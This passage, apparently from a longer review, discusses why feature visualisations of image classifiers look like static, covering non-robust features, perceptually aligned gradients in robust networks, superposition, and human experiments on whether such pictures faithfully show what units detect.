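| Altered photographs, new label determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most surprising, because there every dog might be labelled "cat" and every cat "frog". A network that learned from what people can see in these images would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The new network instead learned mostly from the tiny changes, and what it learned also worked on real photographs.

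In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each training image so that it kept only what a robust network responds to. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was fairly robust. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's activity instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Robustness therefore depends on the dataset as well as the training method.

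Some of the static in activation maximisation may therefore be real evidence. If a faint ripple in the fur helps to tell cats from dogs in photographs, using it is not a mistake, and a picture of the network's "cat" output should contain it. A regulariser that removes the ripple would then hide part of what the network detects. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network while the network relies on such features.

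Their experiment doesn't show that this is true of naive pictures, though, because it used photographs with very small changes, while naive gradient ascent starts from noise and can move much further. One test would be to train a new network only on naive pictures, labelled with the classes they maximise, and see how well it classifies photographs. The evolved fooling images hint at a mixed answer, since a second copy of AlexNet often gave them the same label as the first but rarely with the same high confidence.

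### Bugs as well as features

In one of several published replies, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that exploit errors of one particular classifier and no property of the data. They do not fool other networks, and a new network trained on them does not learn to classify photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls the kind Nakkiran constructed "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights.

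Another objection is that the relabelled images still contain a little visible information about their new labels. A change that makes a dog look more like a cat to a network may also make it look very slightly more like a cat to people. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a network could learn from this. According to Ilyas and colleagues, it adds only a little accuracy when the new labels are random. When the old label determines the new one, the visible content would teach the network the wrong labels, so it is hard to see how leakage could produce 43.7% accuracy.

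In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh raises a problem with Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful non-robust feature. A feature that combines a detector for cats' ears with a fragile pattern unrelated to cats meets the definition, because the detector makes it useful and the pattern makes it non-robust, even though the pattern predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their definition allows this, but point out that networks could not have learned to classify photographs from such patterns.

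Another reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, discusses whether the new network simply copies the old one. Given enough images labelled by any network, a second network might reproduce the first one's behaviour whether or not the tiny changes mean anything. Ilyas and colleagues answer that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, and that a second network learns nothing useful from Nakkiran's examples, even though they also carry one network's labels. This is a good answer, but it doesn't establish how much of a given naive picture consists of useful patterns and how much of bugs, and nobody can tell by looking at the picture.

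### Why the gradients of robust networks look meaningful

Researchers call the gradients of robust networks "perceptually aligned" because following them changes an image in ways that people find meaningful. A simple explanation is that adversarial training stops the network from relying on non-robust features, and Ilyas and colleagues work this out for a linear classifier.

Suppose that the images of two classes have Gaussian distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier's gradient points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so it gives most weight to directions in which images of the same class vary little. Let the classes differ by 1 in a coarse pattern with variance 1 and by 0.1 in a fine pattern with variance 0.01. The coarse difference is 10 times larger, but the gradient points along $(1/1,\; 0.1/0.01) = (1, 10)$, so gradient ascent would draw mostly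 the fine pattern.

In the same model, adversarial training replaces $\Sigma$ by

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $\lambda$ gets smaller as the attacks get stronger. With $\lambda = 1$, the two variances become 2.62 and 1.11, and the gradient becomes (0.38, 0.09). It is now about four parts coarse to one part fine, much closer to the real difference between the classes.

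A preconditioner gives a similar result without retraining the classifier. It multiplies the gradient in each direction by the variance of images in that direction, which turns (1, 10) into (1, 0.1), exactly the difference between the classes. This may be why changing the coordinates and changing the training both give smoother pictures. Of the two, only adversarial training makes the classifier rely less on fine detail. With a preconditioner, the classifier still puts ten times as much weight on the fine pattern as on the coarse one, but the picture no longer shows this.

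Real networks are not linear, and adversarial training isn't the only method that works. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tried randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and averages the network's outputs:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim N(0,\, \sigma^2 I)}\left[ f(x + u) \right]$$

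One experiment used a ResNet-50 trained on photographs with added noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$, half the brightness range. Each step of the search averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image. The resulting pictures resembled their target classes but often lacked overall coherence. The picture for "solar dish", for example, showed several overlapping dishes. More noise tended to produce a single object, while less noise tended to scatter features over the image.

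Kaur and colleagues take this as support for the idea that all robust classifiers have such gradients, and leave the cause open. It is harder to tell from their experiment than from that of Engstrom and colleagues how much of the result comes from the network and how much from the search. Averaging over noisy copies is also a standard regulariser, so the experiment could be described as a modified search on a network trained with noise. Running the same averaging on an ordinary ResNet-50 would show how much the training adds. Some searches also started from random images with the typical colours and layout of the class, which makes the results easier to recognise. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives a possible reason why the training might matter. It starts from the loss for training with Gaussian noise and derives a term that aligns gradients.

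*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives a more general account. It treats natural images as a thin curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. Some small changes to a photograph, such as turning a dog's head, stay on the surface, but most, such as adding static, leave it. A network is off-manifold robust if changes that leave the surface affect its output much less than changes along it.

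They prove that this is the same as having a gradient that lies along the surface. For small random noise $u$, the output changes by about $g \cdot u$, where $g$ is the gradient. The average squared change is then $\sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$ for all the noise and $\sigma^2 \lVert g_{\text{off}} \rVert^2$ for the part that leaves the surface, so

$$\frac{\text{effect of noise off the surface}}{\text{effect of all noise}} = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{off}} \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

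One of the estimates by Salvatore and colleagues suggests that the surface for CIFAR-10 has about 20 dimensions out of 3,072. If so, a gradient in a random direction has 99.3% of its squared length off the surface and would look like static.

The theorem gives two equivalent descriptions of the same property, so it doesn't explain why robust training should produce that property when adversarial training allows changes in every direction equally. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the photographs. A network must stay sensitive to changes along the surface to tell the classes apart, but it loses nothing by becoming insensitive to changes that leave the surface. They acknowledge having no rigorous proof of this.

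Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to increasing levels of robustness, using several methods. At first, only the sensitivity to changes off the surface fell. With more robustness, the sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients most closely resembled those of a diffusion model at an intermediate level of robustness, so the most robust network does not necessarily give the best pictures. In another experiment, they added an irrelevant letter "A" to images of digits, and noise on the letter had little effect on the robust network. A picture made from such a network would presumably leave out irrelevant backgrounds.

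This account has become a common justification for using robust networks, for example in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026). But the theorem only covers tiny changes to photographs. Naive gradient ascent starts from noise, far from the surface, where the theorem doesn't determine the gradient's direction.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) gives another reason to trust the gradients of adversarially trained networks. The loss in adversarial training depends on the network's gradients, whereas ordinary training leaves them partly undetermined, as Srinivas and Fleuret showed. This reason applies only partly to searches that maximise a logit, because adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, for altered photographs as well as for the originals. Adversarial training therefore constrains the gradients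 of the probabilities but not those of this shared part of the logits.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have meaningful gradients, and this also made the classifiers considerably more robust. The link between robustness and meaningful gradients is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, though the result doesn't identify the mechanism.

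### Overlapping features

A newer explanation is based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer with $n$ neurons represents many more than $n$ features by giving each one a direction in the layer's activity. These directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Ordinary images activate only a few features at a time, so this interference stays small.

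A gradient search can add up the interference from many features. Suppose 400 other features each overlap with the "bell pepper" direction by 0.1. Activating each of them at a barely noticeable 0.05 adds $400 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 2$ to the bell pepper feature, although no pepper is present. The image then contains faint traces of 400 unrelated things, which might well look like noise. Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that such interference is a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one.

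They tested it on small networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed more of them into the same space and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In one pair of networks, features overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

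Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image classifier. Gorton and Lewis instead trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a few entries from a large dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately in more robust versions of ResNet-18. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they cannot think of another explanation. One alternative is that robust networks keep less information about the image, including less fine detail, which would make their activity easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap.

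If Ilyas and colleagues are right, some of the static consists of patterns that occur in photographs and predict the class. If the cause is instead superposition, where features overlap inside the network, the static is mostly traces of other features and shows more about how the network stores features than about what it detects. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition also explains the relabelling experiment, because the tiny changes contain combinations of useful features. This would work across architectures only if different networks overlapped their features in similar ways, which is possible if the overlaps reflect the data. Both causes could also operate together. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), it is still an open question whether networks suppress this interference or use it.

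### A robust network is a different network

A robust ResNet-50 gives much clearer pictures than an ordinary one, but they can't be used to find out what the ordinary network has learned, because adversarial training changes what a network learns. According to Ilyas and colleagues, it works by discouraging the network from using some of the patterns that an ordinary network relies on. Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness as a prior on features. Their pictures need no image prior during the search because training has already built one into the network.

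Hidden units in two separately trained networks don't correspond to each other, so a clear picture of stripes from unit 17 of the robust network isn't evidence of what unit 17 of the ordinary network detects. Class outputs do share names, but the robust network's "bell pepper" output may depend on shape and colour while the ordinary network's also depends on fine texture. The robust network does show that naive gradient ascent can find recognisable pictures when the network's gradient leads to them.

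Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on unaltered photographs, which is further evidence that they use different information from ordinary networks. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of photographs correctly and their robust one 57.9%. After adversarial changes to the photographs, the ordinary network classified 0.1% correctly and the robust one 35.2%.

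Newer robust networks do better. The best of the four that Reznik and colleagues used was a large transformer, Swin-L, with 79.7% on unaltered photographs and 62.3% under attack, though it was trained against a different kind of change, of up to 4/255 in any pixel value. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust networks published between 2018 and 2024 with ordinary ones. The 30 ImageNet networks averaged 73.1% on unaltered photographs, 8.5 points below ordinary networks of the same architecture, and only one beat its ordinary counterpart, by 0.4 points. The average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 8/255 in any pixel value, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. About half of the 186 comparisons, none of them on ImageNet, used a closely related architecture because no figure for the same one was available.

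## Whether a recognisable visualisation shows how the network works

Changing the search or the training can turn static into a recognisable picture of a bell pepper. The clearer picture may still not be faithful, where a faithful picture is one that correctly shows what the network responds to in natural images. To find out, people have to examine what the network does with photographs, since looking at the picture only tells them whether they recognise it.

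### Each property without the other

Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds to the grass but not to the cows. A search with a strong image prior might return a realistic picture of cows on grass. The picture would be easy to recognise, but most people would wrongly conclude from it that the unit detects cows. The example comes from *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), which examines how far researchers can rely on such pictures.

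A picture can also be faithful without being recognisable. An image of the weights in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s shows exactly how the classifier responds to any digit, but people would not recognise a 3 or a 7 in it. A neat drawing of a 3 would be easier to recognise but would misrepresent the classifier. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* raises the possibility that the real features of deep networks are also imperceptible to people.

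*Feature Visualization* places regularisers on a spectrum from weak to strong. Weak ones avoid misleading correlations but give pictures with less connection to how the network is used. Strong ones give realistic pictures that may contain misleading correlations. Zhou and colleagues, who sample pictures instead of maximising, also treat realism and faithfulness to the network as often conflicting. The two don't always conflict, since the varied pictures of dog fur from GoogLeNet are recognisable and photographs broadly confirm what they show.

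### Do pictures and photographs take the same path?

If a visualisation of a cat explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). They visualised class outputs because researchers know what those should detect. Comparing all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they chose ten at random and made ten pictures for each, using the regularised method from *Feature Visualization*. They then recorded how each layer responded to these pictures and to ordinary photographs.

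To compare two images, they calculated the rank correlation between the images' activations in a layer, which depends only on the order of the values. If one image activates four units at 0, 2, 5 and 9 and another activates them at 1, 3, 4 and 20, the correlation is 1, because the order is the same. Unrelated orders give a correlation of about 0.

The raw correlations are hard to interpret, since any two photographs have something in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore converted them to a scale:

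$$\text{similarity} = \frac{r_{\text{picture}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{picture}}$ is the average correlation between the pictures of a class and photographs of that class, $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average between photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{different}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes. The similarity is 1 if the cat pictures resemble cat photographs as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 if the pictures resemble them no more than photographs of other classes do.

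The similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images.

A similarity of 0 does not prove that a picture lacks cat features. Suppose that in some layer two cat photographs correlate at 0.30, and a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph at 0.20, partly because both show one object against a smooth background. A cat picture without such a background might correlate with cat photographs at 0.20, which gives a similarity of 0. If it correlated with aeroplane photographs at only 0.10, the difference would still be 0.10, the same as for a real cat photograph. The scale leaves out the picture's correlation with aeroplane photographs, so it can't distinguish a picture that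 lacks cat features from one that has them but doesn't look like a photograph.

Geirhos and colleagues checked whether the visualisations failed simply because they were unfamiliar. They calculated new baselines from two other collections of photographs: ImageNet-V2, a newer set with the same classes, and NINCO, whose objects belong to none of ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other much more than the visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs. Unfamiliar content alone therefore does not explain the result. But both collections contain only photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the visualisations may differ from ImageNet far more than NINCO does. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer control.

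They describe the test as necessary but not sufficient, so a picture can pass without being faithful. The realistic picture of cows on grass would pass, and so would the photographs that activate a unit most, even when they don't show whether the unit detects the bird or the branch.

A picture may correctly show that a class output responds to cats even if it activates that output through unusual activity in the earlier layers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using class pictures to explain the intermediate steps than against using them to find out what the class output detects. It also covers only one network and one way of making pictures.

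### What the maximum and minimum reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what a perfect search could reveal. Let $f(x)$ be a unit's response to an image $x$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a researcher receives the images with the highest and lowest responses, along with both values. The researcher must then predict the response to a new image.

One simple rule is to always guess halfway between the minimum and the maximum, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that no other rule is guaranteed to do better. For any rule and any function $f$, some other function has the same two extreme images with the same values, but the rule's largest error on it is at least half the range. This remains true even if the researcher knows that $f$ is a neural network, that it consists of linear pieces, or that it never switches between rising and falling.

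The proof needs only two functions of a single number $x$ between 0 and 1. The first stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises in a straight line to 1. The second rises to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. Both have a minimum at $x = 0$ and a maximum at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.5$ the first is 0 and the second is 1. Any single prediction for that point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The same pair also shows that the researcher cannot even reliably tell whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

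A smoother example is closer to the problem with visualisations. Let an image have two properties, each between 0 and 1, and let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = a x_1 + (1 - a) x_2$$

with $a$ between 0 and 1. Think of $x_1$ as how clearly the image shows the shape of a bell pepper and $x_2$ as how clearly it shows the texture. For every such $a$, the response is lowest at (0, 0), where it is 0, and highest at (1, 1), where it is 1. A perfect visualisation therefore always shows both shape and texture.

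Now take an image with the shape but not the texture, at (1, 0). A unit with $a = 0.9$ responds to it at 0.9, and a unit with $a = 0.1$ responds at 0.1. One relies mostly on shape and the other mostly on texture, but their visualisations are identical. (A remark in the proofs of *Don't trust your eyes* treats a linear function of two inputs as fully recoverable when its minimum is at (0, 0). This example contradicts the remark, though the theorem doesn't depend on it.)

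Extra assumptions about $f$ help only if they are very strong. Even if $f$ is known to be convex (it never curves downwards), the worst error is still at least a quarter of the range. A known limit on how steeply $f$ can change may help if the limit is low enough. If $f$ is known to be a straight-line function of one input, it can be recovered completely from its two extremes.

The result also depends on which images the search allows. Suppose it considers only images of length 1, so that $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$. The best image is then proportional to the weights, about (0.99, 0.11) for the shape unit and (0.11, 0.99) for the texture unit, so the pictures show how the units differ. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make some functions recoverable in this way. Limiting contrast can therefore make a picture more faithful, at least for a linear unit.

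The theorem also concerns only the finished pictures. In the example the gradient is $(a, 1 - a)$ everywhere, so computing it once gives the weights. Ten steps of size 0.1 from (0, 0) lead to (0.9, 0.1) for one unit and (0.1, 0.9) for the other. If the search continues within the permitted range, both runs end at (1, 1), and the weights can't be recovered from that point.

### Whether trained networks are like the worst case

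The theorem proves that a misleading function exists for every rule, but not that training on photographs tends to produce one. Networks trained on similar data might resemble each other enough that a researcher's guesses are usually right.

Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions that a network could easily learn through ordinary training, and that each belongs to a large family of similar functions. They also accept that the training data could make such functions more or less likely. Settling this would require knowing which functions training typically produces from realistic data, which is a large open problem in learning theory.

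The objection seems right but limited. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on the extremes alone, but it does not show how often the pictures mislead in practice. Researchers also rarely have only the extremes, and can measure the unit's response to as many photographs as they need.

Geirhos and colleagues looked for a link between the theory and real units, expecting people to find a unit easier to interpret if its response was closer to linear. For 84 units in Inception-V1, they ran gradient ascent from photographs that activate the unit strongly and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. Units whose gradient changed direction less in the first few steps were somewhat easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A second measure, how far the whole path deviated from a straight line, barely correlated with interpretability (0.02). They call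 the evidence preliminary, and the second result supports that caution.

### Whether people can predict a unit's response

Experiments with people test visualisations of trained networks directly. A faithful visualisation that people understand should help them predict how a unit in the network responds to photographs they haven't seen.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* reports accuracies of 82% with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, from a laboratory experiment in which only 10 people chose between two photographs. A second experiment, with 23 people, gave 72% and 91%. Accuracy with synthetic pictures was ten points lower than in the first experiment, a drop as large as the original gap, so the size of the advantage for photographs is uncertain. The direction is clearer, because photographs also won when participants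 saw only one reference image (73% against about 65%). Experts did no better than other people. Pictures of units that Olah and colleagues had picked out as easy to interpret helped only slightly more than pictures of random units, and the difference was not significant.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references when the questions are also about photographs. The researchers reply that explanations are mainly supposed to show how units behave on natural inputs. This only partly answers the objection, because people can match photographs without knowing what the unit detects. For example, nine photographs of birds on branches help a participant choose a tenth, whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch.

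The covered-photograph task that Zimmermann and colleagues used in 2021 is better suited to this problem. The two copies of the photograph differ only in whether a 90 × 90 pixel square covers the most important part for the unit or the least important one, so participants have to know which part matters. Photographs had no advantage in this task, which fits the idea that some of their earlier advantage came from matching whole scenes.

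But the synthetic pictures did not do better either, although they are supposed to isolate causes. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible would have been correct about 63% of the time, only about five points less than people scored with synthetic pictures.

The task may also be too insensitive to detect a real difference. In one condition, Zimmermann and colleagues blurred each reference photograph except for the patch that mattered most to the unit. This nearly reveals the answer, yet people did no better than with ordinary photographs. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants. If these advantages barely raise the score, the experiment is weak evidence that synthetic pictures contain no extra causal information, but stronger evidence that people get little practical benefit from them.

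Both experiments used GoogLeNet, the network for which researchers had originally tuned the visualisation method. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again asked people to choose between two photographs, but tested nine networks, including newer convolutional networks and vision transformers. They collected more than 130,000 answers online from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of those answers passed all their quality checks. Each participant saw nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly.

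With photographs as references, people got about 80% right for each of the nine networks. Synthetic pictures were less helpful for every network. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave significantly more helpful synthetic pictures than the ordinary version, as one would expect, since they look much clearer. Even for this network, photographs were still far more helpful.

Accuracy dropped most when the questions used slightly less extreme photographs. At first, the two photographs were those with the strongest and weakest responses in all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues then used photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses, which still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the others do. Accuracy with synthetic pictures fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing, and accuracy with photographs also fell steeply.

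People who had seen the extremes could predict little else, as one would fear from the theorem. Mode collapse could also be a reason, because the references may show one facet and the new photograph another. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this on the grounds that each unit's responses form a smooth distribution with a single peak. That doesn't rule out mode collapse, because two facets need not form two peaks if photographs of both, such as cats and cars, produce responses that range smoothly from weak to strong.

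### When the right answer requires no understanding

A newer experiment casts doubt on these scores. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-photograph task but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it detects. People should then have scored 50% by chance, but they scored 60.0% in a test of ResNet-50 with 62 people and 53.6% in a test of the transformer ViT-B/32 with 46.

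The likely reason is that participants worked by elimination. If the weakly activating references show corn, a participant can reject the photograph of corn and be right without knowing what the unit detects. How well this works depends on the network. In the 2023 experiments, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. The ResNet-50 score is 23 points above its new baseline and the ViT-B/32 score is 26 or 27 points above its own, so ViT-B/32 has the larger gain.

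Elimination can't explain all of the participants' accuracy. When participants in the earlier laboratory experiment saw a single synthetic picture and no weakly activating images, they still scored about 65%. Synthetic pictures therefore contain some usable information about real units. But part of the 72% and 82% that people scored with the full set of references may come from the weakly activating images, which show what the unit does not detect.

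Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants could not answer by elimination. Participants either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond, or described the feature in their own words. The analysis included 377 people and features from six vision transformers. On the clicking task, where a score of 50 means an average response at the chosen spot, scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, to 86 for ViT-B/16, an ordinary classifier.

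Participants were most confident when they described DINOv2's features, even though DINOv2 came last on the clicking task and in how well their descriptions agreed. People's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore a poor guide to whether they do. The study can't show how much synthetic pictures contribute, because every participant saw a MACO picture together with nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature responds.

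### From a picture to a hypothesis

Researchers who use these pictures do not usually claim that the pictures are enough on their own. *Feature Visualization* says that the method will never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and presents it as one tool among several. The paper defends optimised images as a source of hypotheses that researchers can check against photographs from the dataset.

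The dog-fur unit might detect a dog's head or just fur texture. Only the texture hypothesis predicts a response to a photograph that has the texture but no dog, such as the one of the spoon. That photograph is therefore more informative than another photograph of a dog, which would fit both hypotheses.

The experiments with people don't refute this defence, because the participants could only look at the reference images and answer. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues tested a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic pictures, and it helped no more than either kind alone. But the participants couldn't check one kind against the other as a researcher can, by deciding in advance what a hypothesis predicts, looking for photographs that could contradict it, and measuring the unit's response.

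The choice of photographs then matters. If cows and grass always occur together, the photographs that most strongly activate the unit that detects grass would all show cows on grass, and they would seem to confirm a picture of cows. To separate the two, the researcher needs a photograph of a cow on sand and one of a meadow without cows. If the dataset has neither, the researcher can edit a photograph, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they erased the bird to test the captioning network. Photographs that activate the unit moderately are also worth including, since people's predictions failed on those.

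Geirhos and colleagues start out more sceptical but make a similar recommendation. They advise using feature visualisation to explore but not to confirm, always combining it with other methods, and running their path test on any new way of making pictures. They also advise against relying on visualisations to audit a network that somebody else trained, because someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs stays almost the same.
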